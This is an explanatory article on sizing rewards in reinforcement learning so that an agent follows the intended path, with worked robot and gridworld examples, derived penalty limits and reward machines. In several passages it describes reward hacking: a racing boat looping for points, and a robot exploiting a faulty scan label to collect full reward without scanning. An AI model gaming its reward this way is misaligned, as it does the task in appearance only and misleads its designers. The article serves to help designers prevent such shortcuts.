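# Setting reward sizes so that a reinforcement learning agent takes the intended path

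## How rewards determine what an agent does

Reinforcement learning is a method of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After every action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Engineers use the method to teach robots to walk and grasp, to build game-playing programs and, more recently, to train language models to carry out tasks. The designer writes a rule that assigns the rewards and leaves the agent to find the steps itself. A designer who wants a particular sequence of steps (the intended path) therefore has to size the rewards so that this sequence earns a higher total than anything else the agent could do. If another course earns more, a well-trained agent will take that one instead. It is usually a shorter course that skips steps (a shortcut).

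### The basic terms

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot in an office building starts with a parcel on board, two steps from its charging dock. Its designer wants it to deliver the parcel to an office down the corridor and return to the dock.

A *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that matters for what happens next. For the robot, that is where it stands and whether it still has the parcel. An *action* is a choice open to the agent in a state, such as driving a metre forward or releasing the parcel. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which for the robot ends when it plugs into the dock or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. A *trajectory* is the complete sequence of states and actions in an episode, such as a twelve-step trip to the office and back to the dock. The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number after each step. The robot's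 designer has chosen 10 for docking after the delivery, 4 for docking with the parcel still on board, and 0 for every other step. Docking with the parcel is rewarded because an idle robot does less harm on its charger than in the corridor.

The *return* is the total reward of a trajectory. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines it in the usual way, which for rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on comes to

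G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full, and the delivery trip has a return of 10. With γ = 0.9, the same 10, arriving on the twelfth step, counts for 3.1. A task that never ends needs discounting to keep the sum finite, but *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that practitioners often discount in tasks with episodes too.

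A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as turning left at the junction when carrying the parcel. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state when the agent follows the policy. For example, the value is 10 when the robot has delivered the parcel, is one step from the dock, and follows a policy that docks next. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return. With γ = 1, an optimal policy for the robot delivers the parcel. In the examples below, γ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

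### Why no reward is large or small by itself

A reward of 10 for a delivery is large or small only relative to what the robot's other options earn. Delivering and docking earns 10, docking at once with the parcel still on board earns 4, and driving around until time runs out earns 0, so the robot delivers. If the designer raised the 4 to 11, the robot would dock at once instead, even though delivering would still earn 10.

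*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) makes this precise by treating a reward function and a discount factor together as a ranking, by return, of all trajectories that start in the same state. Changing the discount factor can reorder this ranking even if the rewards stay the same. At γ = 0.9, the delivery counts for 3.1, as above, while the reward of 4 for docking at once arrives on the second step and counts for 3.6, so the robot should dock at once.

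When outcomes depend on chance, the reward function ranks probability distributions over trajectories by their expected return. Suppose one delivery trip in ten ends with the robot falling down a staircase, and the designer sets the reward for a fall at −40. The expected return of attempting the delivery is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, which is still higher than the 4 for docking at once. At −60 it is 3, so docking at once is better. Both reward functions rank delivery above docking and docking above a fall, but the best behaviour differs, so a designer who has ranked the outcomes correctly may still have the gaps between their rewards wrong.

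### Multiplying the rewards and adding to them

Two simple changes to a reward function look equally harmless, and only one of them is.

Multiply every reward by the same positive number c. Each term in the return grows by the factor c, so the return of every trajectory becomes cG, and so does every expected return. Whichever policy came out on top still does. The number has to be positive: zero would erase all the differences, and a negative number would turn the ranking upside down. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study of how far behaviour reveals the reward behind it, lists this scaling among the changes that preserve the set of optimal policies. The practical meaning is that only the ratios between rewards matter to the optimal policy. A designer can fix the delivery at 10 once and for all and choose every other number relative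 to it. (The result covers which policy is best, not how easily a program learns it, and neural networks can be sensitive to the scale of their rewards.)

Now add the same number k to the reward of every step. A trajectory of n steps gains k(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹), or simply kn without discounting. If all trajectories have the same length, they all gain the same amount and the ranking stands. The same holds for a task that never ends, where with γ below 1 every trajectory gains k/(1 − γ). But episodes of different lengths gain different amounts, and the ranking can change. For the robot, without discounting:

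| Course of action | Steps | Original return | Every reward × 10 | 1 subtracted per step | 1 added per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver, then dock | 12 | 10 | 100 | −2 | 22 |
| Dock at once | 2 | 4 | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Circle the corridor until time runs out | 100 | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |

Subtracting 1 per step makes docking at once the best of the three courses. Delivering gives 6 more reward than docking at once but takes ten more steps, so docking at once becomes better than delivering when the penalty per step exceeds 0.6. Adding 1 per step makes circling better than docking at once or delivering. Circling for 88 steps and then delivering would be better still, with a total reward of 110.

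The standard mathematics treats a finished episode as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives a reward of 0 on every further step. Adding k only to the steps before the end therefore changes the value of continuing compared with stopping. The 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* mentions the positive linear transformation "familiar from utility theory" as one that keeps the optimal policy. In utility theory, such a transformation may include a constant, which is added once to each outcome. Adding a constant once to the whole return would also keep the optimal policy, but a constant on each step is added as many times as there are steps, so it can change which policy is optimal.

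Two tasks in *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic environments, show that the sign of the reward alone can determine what an agent should do. Each task has only three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. The tasks are identical except that every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other, so the agent should stay as long as possible in the first and leave at once in the second.

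The effect has caused trouble in practice even where designers had not deliberately added a constant. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied imitation learning in which a second network scores how closely the agent's actions resemble an expert's, and the score serves as the reward. One common formula for the score can never go below zero. They worked through a case in which the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while another trajectory steps back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The step back gets almost no reward, but it lets the agent collect the reward for the first move a second time. At γ = 0.99, the detour has a lower return than the expert's route only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final move. With a fully trained scoring network, the two rewards are about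 0.3 and 0.477, a ratio of 63%. The detour then returns about 1.06 and the expert's route 0.77, so an agent that maximised this reward would not imitate the expert.

Another common reward formula is always negative, so it instead encourages the agent to end the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies *survival bias* and *termination bias*. Termination bias does damage only when there is a quicker way to end the episode than finishing the task, such as the exit two steps from the delivery robot. To address the cause, Kostrikov and colleagues proposed having the agent learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of leaving that reward at 0 by default.

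### What can go wrong

Suppose the trained robot goes to its dock still carrying the parcel. At least three faults could cause this, and they require different fixes.

The reward may favour the wrong path, so that the shortcut has the higher return, as in the table's column with 1 subtracted per step. The training then worked correctly, and the fix is to change the rewards. Much of what the literature calls reward hacking is of this kind, such as the racing boat that looped in place for points instead of winning its race.

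The reward may also be right, but the agent may have failed to learn the path. Suppose delivery has the higher return, but the robot never reached the office during its trial runs. It then never received the 10 and could not learn from it. To tell this case from a wrong reward, the designer can add up the rewards along both trajectories and see which total is larger. Watching the trained robot is not enough, because a poor result may come from the reward or from the training. *Quantifying Differences In Reward Functions* (2020) makes this criticism of the usual way to judge a reward function learned from people's data, which is to train a policy on it and see how the policy behaves.

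The same paper adds that such a test covers only the environment in which it is run, so it can miss a reward function that is right only in training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a navigation robot whose designer expects grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching its target quickly and for keeping off the grass. Her reward function leaves out lava, so when the robot meets lava, it drives through. Watching the robot on grass and dirt would not have exposed the omission, because a penalty for lava does not change behaviour where there is no lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) raises the same worry about a self-driving car whose reward function was designed in clear weather.

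A change as ordinary as a longer corridor can also change which policy is best. Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of −0.5 per step. In the building where it trained, delivery returns 10 − 6 = 4 and docking at once returns 4 − 1 = 3, so it delivers. In a larger building, the round trip takes 20 steps, so delivery returns 10 − 10 = 0 and the best policy is to dock. The reward function is the same and has no gap like the one in the lava example, but its reward sizes don't suit the longer corridor.

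*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem with similar symptoms, in which agents go wrong in a new setting even though the reward function is still correct there. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it and received repeated negative rewards. In another experiment, an agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 when it collided with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. Monsters were almost always present during the 25-step training episodes. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed them all and then kept gathering shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost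 exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

Training on longer episodes stopped the shield-gathering without any change to the rewards, so the problem was in what the agent had learned. Goal misgeneralization is therefore a failure of learning, even though it shows up only in a new environment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes it from a loss of ability, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings may stop doing anything useful. Shah and colleagues also produced a loss of ability by flipping the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, after which it got stuck near the top of the map.

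### What a designer needs to find out

*MLREF* (2026), which describes a method for writing reward functions using language models, states that the choice of reward function "entirely determines the behavior that is learned". This is true of the optimal policy once the environment and discount factor are fixed, but it is too strong for trained agents, as the shield-gatherers show. Still, the designer expresses the task through the reward, and better training will only make errors in reward sizes more visible.

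Designers mostly use trial and error to find which reward sizes make the intended path yield more reward than any other, and by what margin. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), citing work from 2023, reports that even experts commonly arrive at their reward functions this way, and that the results still suffer from reward hacking and from mismatches with what people prefer.

*MLREF* treats the choice of reward sizes as a search that a program could run. The goal is to find, among all candidate reward functions, the one whose trained policy scores highest on a separate measure of fitness. In this form, each candidate requires a training run, and someone still has to write the measure of fitness.

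Before training, a designer can check the reward sizes only by inspecting the rule and adding up the rewards along whatever trajectories they think to write down. After training, they can watch the robot, but if it sits on its dock with the parcel still on board, any of the faults above could have caused that behavior.

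## When the intended path earns more than the shortcut

Suppose the delivery robot now starts in a corridor with a parcel on board and covers one metre per step. A scanning station is two metres to its left, and the office is three metres to its right. The designer wants the robot to scan the parcel and then deliver it, which takes eight steps: two to the station, one for the scan and five to the office. The robot could also skip the scan and drive straight to the office in three steps, but then somebody there has to enter the parcel by hand. Or it could call a member of staff to collect the parcel, which takes one step. All three outcomes end the episode.

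The designer sets a terminal reward of 10 for delivering a scanned parcel, 6 for delivering an unscanned one and −5 for calling staff. She also wants a step penalty, because a slow robot blocks the corridor. She needs to know how large the penalty can be before the robot stops scanning.

### The limit on the step penalty

Let the intended path take n steps and end in a reward G, and let the shortcut take m steps and end in a reward S. (G here is a single reward, not the return.) Every step costs c. Without discounting, the two returns are G − cn and S − cm, so the intended path wins when

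G − cn > S − cm

If the intended path is the longer one, this rearranges to

c < (G − S)/(n − m)

The penalty per step has to stay below the extra reward for doing the job properly divided by the number of extra steps it takes. For the robot, the limit is (10 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.8.

| Step penalty c | Scan, then deliver | Deliver unscanned | Call staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **10** | 6 | −5 |
| 0.5 | **6** | 4.5 | −5.5 |
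| 1 | 2 | **3** | −6 |
| 3 | −14 | **−3** | −8 |
| 6 | −38 | −12 | **−11** |

The robot does best to scan the parcel if the penalty is below 0.8, deliver it unscanned if the penalty is between 0.8 and 5.5, and call staff at once if the penalty is above 5.5. At exactly 0.8, scanning and skipping the scan tie with a return of 3.6.

Each alternative to the intended path sets its own limit on the penalty per step, and the penalty must stay below the smallest of these limits. For calling staff, the limit is 15/7, or about 2.14. For delivering without scanning, it is only 4/5, or 0.8, because skipping the scan gives up just 4 in reward and saves five steps. A designer who considered only calling staff, which looks like the worse failure, might choose a penalty of 1.5 and get a robot that never scans.

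According to the formula, the designer could also raise the limit by changing the rewards or shortening the intended path. Raising G from 10 to 14 doubles the limit to 1.6, as does lowering S from 6 to 2. Moving the station one metre closer to the robot's starting point saves two steps on the intended path and raises the limit to 4/3. If S is as large as G, no positive penalty makes the intended path earn more than the shortcut.

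### Discounting favours short paths

Now remove the step penalty and discount instead. The terminal reward arrives on the last step, so the intended path returns γ⁷ × 10 and the shortcut γ² × 6. Dividing both by γ² leaves the condition γ⁵ × 10 > 6, or

γ > 0.6^(1/5) ≈ 0.903

At γ = 0.9, the intended path has a return of 4.78 and the shortcut has a return of 4.86. A robot that maximizes its return will therefore skip the scan, even though the reward rule includes no time penalty.

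This condition depends on the five-step difference between the paths, not on their total lengths. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that under this kind of discounting, a delay of k steps multiplies a reward's weight by γᵏ no matter when the delay occurs. If the robot had to drive another twenty metres down the corridor before choosing a route, the threshold for γ would still be 0.903. For any pair of paths without a step penalty, the intended path earns more when G/S exceeds 1/γ^(n − m). At γ = 0.9 with five extra steps, G/S must exceed 1.69, so the designer's ratio of 10 to 6, about 1.67, is slightly too small. At γ = 0.99, the same ratio is large enough for up to 50 extra steps.

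With both a discount factor and a step penalty, the limit becomes

c < (γⁿ⁻¹G − γᵐ⁻¹S)/(γᵐ + γᵐ⁺¹ + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

The bottom of the fraction still counts the extra steps, each with its discounted weight. With γ = 1 this is the earlier formula.

| Discount factor γ | Limit on the step penalty c |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | none: the shortcut wins even at c = 0 |

Engineers often choose the discount factor γ for reasons unrelated to the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists interpret it as a person's willingness to trade the present for the future, whereas in reinforcement learning it also helps the calculations converge, so people often tune it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that agents built on neural networks generally perform much more stably with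 γ below 1, even when the task involves no discounting. *Why wait?* (2026) describes such agents as "made impatient by design". An engineer who lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.9 to stabilize the parcel robot's training also changes which path is best.

Raising γ does not always make the intended path earn more than the shortcut. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with a fork. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². That exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below this range, the 50 is discounted too heavily, and above it, the −50 cancels most of the gain. A shortcut with a delayed penalty can therefore have the higher return at a middling discount factor but not at a high or low one. The safe procedure is to compute the returns at the value of γ that training will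 use.

A mild preference for short paths can also be useful. Without discounting or a step penalty, a robot that drives back and forth before scanning and delivering still earns 10. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, there is a threshold for γ above which the best policy has the highest success rate and, among policies with that success rate, the shortest expected path. For any γ above 0.903 and below 1, the parcel robot's best policy is to scan and deliver without wasting steps.

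### When the intended path can fail

So far the intended path has always paid. Suppose instead that the scanner garbles the label on three parcels in ten, and a parcel with a garbled label earns nothing on delivery. The robot cannot tell when this has happened, so it drives all eight steps either way. Its expected return is 0.7 × 10 − 8c, and the condition becomes

7 − 8c > 6 − 3c

which gives c < 0.2. A failure rate of 30% has cut the limit to a quarter of what it was. The reason is that the loss comes out of the 4-point difference between the rewards, not out of the whole 10. The expected reward falls by 3, and only 1 is left to pay for five extra steps.

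The designer can use the same condition to work out how reliable the scanner has to be. With no step penalty, scanning is worthwhile if the scanner works more than 60% of the time. At c = 0.5, it has to work more than 85% of the time.

Discounting and the chance of a failed scan both reduce the expected return from the intended path. With no step penalty, γ has to exceed (6/7)^(1/5), or about 0.970, when the scanner is unreliable, compared with about 0.903 when it is reliable. Under the same reward function, a robot trained at γ = 0.95 would scan in a building with a good scanner and skip the scan in a building with a poor one.

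If the robot can see whether the label is garbled and scan again when it is, it needs 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 scans on average. This brings the path to 8.43 steps, and every delivery earns a reward of 10. The limit on c rises to 4/5.43 ≈ 0.74, close to its original value, because the robot can now respond to a failed scan, even though the scanner is no better than before. Its behaviour is no longer a fixed sequence of eight steps, so the designer has to compare policies rather than two paths.

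### One inequality for every alternative action

A policy also has to be right in places off the intended path. Suppose somebody pushes the robot to within one metre of the office with its parcel still unscanned. Going back to scan and then delivering now takes ten steps, while delivering directly takes one. The limit on the step penalty is now (10 − 6)/(10 − 1), or about 0.44. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot scans when it starts from its usual place but skips the scan after the push.

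A designer can check whether a policy is optimal by comparing, in each state, the return from following the policy with the return from taking a different action once and then following the policy again. If no single departure increases the return in any state, no combination of departures will either, so the policy is optimal. This avoids having to list every possible trajectory from every state, which soon becomes impractical even in a small world.

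This is the basis of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which deals with working backwards from an agent's behaviour to the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A designer with an intended policy in mind needs the same set. Write π(s) for the action that the policy chooses in state s, and Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The policy is optimal when

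Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every other action a

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition for tasks with a fixed number of steps and adds that if every inequality is strict, the policy is the only optimal one.

The parcel robot has ten states in which it must act: five positions short of the office, each with the parcel scanned or unscanned. It has four actions, which are to move left, move right, scan and call staff. Each state therefore has three alternatives to the intended action, which makes 30 inequalities. They fall into groups:

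- Nineteen concern wasted steps, such as moving right from the starting point with an unscanned parcel and then turning back. They hold for any c above 0.
- Ten concern calling staff. The tightest of them requires c to be below 1.67.
- One concerns delivering the unscanned parcel from one metre away. It requires c to be below 0.44.

Without discounting, any penalty between 0 and 0.44 makes the intended policy the only optimal one in all ten states. If the designer is sure that the robot will always start from the same place and nobody will ever push it, she can use a penalty of up to 0.8.

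Each inequality is linear in the rewards. Once the policy is fixed, so is the average number of times the agent collects each reward, and a return is just the rewards multiplied by those numbers and added up. If the reward depends only on the current state, the condition is simpler still. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives it: the current state's reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out, and the comparison is between the expected values of the next state. Ng and Russell write the whole system in one line,

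(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a

Here R is the list of rewards, one per state, and I is the identity matrix. P* is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and Pₐ is the corresponding table for action a. The term (I − γP*)⁻¹ adds up the discounted future visits to every state, so multiplying it by R gives the value of each state.

Such a system of inequalities usually has far too many solutions. A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies every inequality, because it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell treat this surplus as the central difficulty of their problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the solutions, once the overall scale of the rewards is fixed, as a polytope, a region with flat sides. On a side of the region, some other action ties with the intended one, so a designer wants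 a point well inside, which a linear program can find.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues used inequalities of this kind to build a reward function and compared it with an ordinary one. Their test world was a small grid with a goal worth +1 and a fire worth −1, in which 35% of moves slip sideways. They wanted extremely cautious behaviour: next to the fire, the agent should move only in directions from which it could not slip into the flames, and rely on slips to make progress. With the constructed reward, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of the two target policies. The ordinary reward seems to describe the task fairly, but it makes other policies optimal, so the agent's behaviour still differed slightly from the target after it had stopped improving.

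Each of these inequalities assumes that the agent will follow the policy on all later steps. *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025) gives a two-step example where this matters. An agent can stay where it is and earn 1 on each step, for a total of 2. It can also move, which earns 0.5, and then choose between a reward of 2.5 and a reward of 1. Moving and then taking the 2.5 gives the best total, 3. But an agent that moves and then takes the 1 ends up with 1.5, less than if it had stayed put. The paper compares this with a second reward function that has the same optimal policy but gives 1.5 for each correct action and 1 for each incorrect one, so the correct action earns more at each step whatever the agent does next.

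The trip to the scanning station takes the robot three steps and earns nothing until the robot delivers the parcel, so the trip's value depends on the delivery. The intended path has the higher return, but a robot that cannot yet find its way from the station to the office gets no benefit from scanning.

### Behaviour that no reward on states can single out

For one complete policy, the inequalities always have a solution with a margin. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy in any environment is optimal under some reward function. For a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state, one such function gives 0 for the action the policy would choose and −1 for any other. The policy then returns 0, and any departure from it makes the return negative.

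*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that the discount rate does not affect which sets of policies a designer can make optimal by choosing rewards. With rewards of 10 and 6, the parcel robot skips the scan at γ = 0.9, but the designer can make it scan by raising the 10 to 10.2.

A designer who writes a reward that dictates every action has to know the right action in every state, which leaves little for the agent to learn. Designers usually ask for something looser, but some of these looser requests can't be expressed as a reward. Abel and colleagues studied three kinds: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they found cases in which no reward function works if the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

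Their simplest counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose each action in exactly one of the states. For example, a robot might pass two light switches at night and have to leave exactly one light on. Its state records only which switch it is at. Let x₁ and x₀ be the rewards for leaving the first light on or off, and y₁ and y₀ the same for the second.

| First light | Second light | Return | Acceptable? |
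|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x₁ + y₀ | Yes |
| Off | On | x₀ + y₁ | Yes |
| On | On | x₁ + y₁ | No |
| Off | Off | x₀ + y₀ | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to x₁ + x₀ + y₁ + y₀, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable returns therefore can't both be higher than both unacceptable ones, because their sum would then be higher too. Discounting multiplies the y terms by γ in both sums, so the sums stay equal. In the paper's *Appendix*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues state that no discount factor, and no change to how actions move the agent between the states, makes the task expressible.

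The designer can still get either acceptable outcome by itself. For example, she can get the first light on and the second off by rewarding exactly those actions. But she cannot accept both outcomes while rejecting the other two.

The request for *at least* one light on is easier to reward. A reward of 1 per light gives returns of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so every acceptable outcome beats the unacceptable one. But the designer cannot make the three acceptable outcomes equally good, even if she has no preference among them. That would require x₁ = x₀ and y₁ = y₀, and leaving both lights off would then score the same as the rest.

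Tasks that sound ordinary can have the same difficulty. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in a post also titled *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of going all the way round a block, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going, and a reward based only on the agent's position cannot account for that.

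To estimate how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share with a suitable one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that the problem is not confined to contrived examples, but it doesn't measure how often the problem arises in practice, because real designers' requests are not much like random sets of policies. Some full rankings of policies are also impossible to produce with a reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* considers 12 strict rankings of the four policies in a two-state world, and only six of them can come from a reward function.

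Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that suits them all. A designer who moves a robot to a new building may therefore find that no adjustment of the old reward sizes works in both buildings, so she needs to know beforehand where the robot will operate.

### Keeping a record of completed steps

The light-switch task becomes easy if the state also records whether the first light is on. The designer can then give the robot a reward of 1 at the second switch if it does the opposite of what it did at the first. Tasks with a required order need a similar record.

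The parcel robot already has such a record, because its state includes whether the parcel was scanned. Suppose instead that its state contains only its position. The reward for reaching the office can no longer depend on the scan, so G equals S, and the limit (G − S)/(n − m) is 0. Any step penalty or discounting then makes the shortcut better. The designer could reward the scan itself, but then the robot could scan the same parcel repeatedly for more reward.

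The robot's policy has the same limitation. At its starting point, the robot has to go left before the scan and right afterwards. A deterministic policy based only on position cannot do both, so even a reward that ranked the trajectories correctly would not get the robot to follow the intended path.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, supply the missing record in a standard form. A reward machine is a short list of stages with rules for moving between them. In its simple version it consists of a finite set of stages, a starting stage, one or more final stages, a rule that gives the next stage when certain events occur, and a rule that gives the reward. A separate piece of code, the labelling function, looks at each step the agent takes and reports which events have occurred. For the parcel robot, the machine could look like this, with the step penalty c subtracted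 on every step:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscanned | Robot scans the parcel | Scanned | 0 |
| Unscanned | Robot reaches the office | End | 6 |
| Scanned | Robot reaches the office | End | 10 |
| Either | Robot calls staff | End | −5 |
| Either | None of these | No change | 0 |

On the intended path, the robot drives two metres left while the machine stays at "unscanned". The scan moves the machine to "scanned" without any reward. The robot then drives five metres right to the office, where it receives a reward of 10, for a return of 10 − 8c. If it drives straight to the office, the machine is still at "unscanned" when it arrives, and the return is 6 − 3c. These returns are the same as at the beginning of the example, so the limit on c is again 0.8.

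The reward for arriving at the office still depends on what happened earlier, but only through the agent's position and stage. If the agent sees both, each pair of position and stage is an ordinary state, and all the earlier conditions apply. Five positions and two stages give the ten states and 30 inequalities above. If the stage were hidden, the agent would face the same impossible choice at its starting point.

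Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. Their reward machine gives a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing for arriving without it. If the robot steps on a decoration, the episode ends without reward. A single reward machine thus specifies both the order of the steps and something the robot must never do.

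The record also helps with learning. Any ordinary algorithm can treat each pair of position and stage as a state, and it keeps any guarantee it has of finding the optimal policy. But it learns slowly, because what it learns in one stage does not help in another. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore let the agent reuse each step for all stages. When the parcel robot reaches the office without having scanned a parcel, it also works out what the same step would have earned with a scanned one. By the time it first scans a parcel, it may already know the way to the office. This method is also guaranteed to reach an optimal policy in worlds small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every state and action.

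Another of their methods can bring back a shortcut. It trains a separate policy for each leg of the task and gives each policy a bonus for completing its leg. In the coffee example, the first policy learns to go to the nearest coffee machine, even if a machine further away would make the whole trip shorter. The reward machine ranks the two trips correctly, but the bonus for the first leg doesn't depend on the rest of the trip.

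A reward machine has a finite number of stages, so it can base rewards on sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions, but not on an open-ended count, such as how many times the robot has ever visited a room. It also relies on the labelling function to report events correctly. If the labelling function reports a scan whenever the robot arrives at the station, even when it scans nothing, the robot can turn round at once and deliver the unscanned parcel in seven steps. It still collects the full 10, so its return is 10 − 7c, which is higher than the intended path's return at any positive penalty.

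## What a penalty on every step does

In the parcel robot's corridor, the step penalty mattered because the paths had different lengths. When moves can go wrong, the penalty also determines how much risk the agent should take to save a step. The standard illustration comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent moves around a grid of three rows and four columns, shown here with letters for the squares:

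| A | B | C | Exit, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Wall | E | Exit, −1 |
| Start | F | G | H |

The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. Reaching either exit ends the episode. Every other square gives the same reward R, so a step penalty of 0.04 means R = −0.04. Rewards are not discounted.

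Two routes lead from Start to the +1 exit in five moves. One goes up and along the top, through D, A, B and C. The other goes along the bottom and then up, through F, G, E and C, passing next to the −1 exit. If the agent moves up, up, right, right, right regardless of where it lands, it reaches +1 only about 33% of the time. It therefore needs a policy that covers every square it might slip into.

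### How the best policy changes with the penalty

The chapter describes the optimal policy for several values of R:

| Reward per step R | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk of falling into −1 |
| −0.04 | Go the long way round from G instead of passing the −1 exit |
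| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, even if that means pushing against walls |
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits for ever |

Each change comes from a choice between a slower option with a better average exit reward and a quicker option with a worse one. The parcel robot's limit on the penalty applies here too, with averages: the gain in exit reward divided by the number of extra steps. Solving the chapter's equations square by square gives the main switching points:

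| Square | Slower option | Quicker option | Extra steps | Gain in exit reward | Switches at R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | Push down against the wall | Move left | 10.0 | 0.22 | −0.022 |
| E | Push left against the wall | Move up | 9.0 | 0.25 | −0.027 |
| G | Go back and round the top | Move up past the −1 exit | 4.3 | 0.19 | −0.045 |
| F | Go back and round the top | Go through G and E | 2.9 | 0.24 | −0.085 |
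| H | Head for +1 | Move up into −1 | 3.0 | 1.36 | −0.45 |
| E | Head for +1 | Move right into −1 | 0.95 | 1.57 | −1.65 |

In H, just below the −1 exit, a move to the left has a 10% chance of slipping up into the exit. Pushing down against the outer wall avoids that risk, but the agent then reaches G only by slipping left, which takes ten tries on average. Pushing down therefore takes about ten extra steps and removes an 11% chance of ending at −1 instead of +1. Removing that chance is worth 0.22 in expected reward, or 0.022 per extra step.

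At R = −0.04, pushing against walls loses more reward than it saves, so the agent in E moves up and risks slipping into the −1 exit. In G, it still goes the long way round, which takes 8.4 steps on average instead of 4.1 but cuts the chance of ending at −1 from 12% to 3%. Once the penalty exceeds 0.085 per step, the shortcut is the better choice from F as well.

The last two rows of the table concern giving up by taking the −1 exit. From E, heading for +1 takes only about one more step on average than walking into the −1 exit, and it raises the average exit reward by 1.57. The bad exit is therefore the better choice only when the penalty per step is larger than the difference between most outcomes in the grid.

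The chapter prints −0.4278 and −1.6284 for these two rows, but its equations give −0.45 and −1.65. Gao (2021), in lecture notes on the same grid titled *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, says that the agent in E heads for +1 at every R below −1.6284, but this is correct only down to about −1.65.

If R is above 0, every extra step increases the total, and an agent that never leaves collects an unlimited amount. The agent then only has to avoid moves that could slip it into an exit. In E and H it pushes against the walls, as it did for R just below 0, but in C it now turns away from the +1 exit too. Gao sums up the pattern as "the better the conditions, the more conservative the policy".

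### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Suppose the agent always begins at Start and follows the optimal policy. The same equations then give these results:

| Reward per step R | Average number of steps | Episodes ending at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 7.7 | 0% |
| −0.03 | 6.7 | 1.4% |
| −0.08 | 6.7 | 1.4% |
| −0.09 | 6.4 | 2.7% |
| −0.40 | 6.4 | 2.7% |
| −0.72 | 6.3 | 3.6% |
| −0.74 | 5.9 | 19% |
| −1.50 | 5.9 | 19% |
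| −1.60 | 5.1 | 79% |
| −1.70 | 5.0 | 89% |

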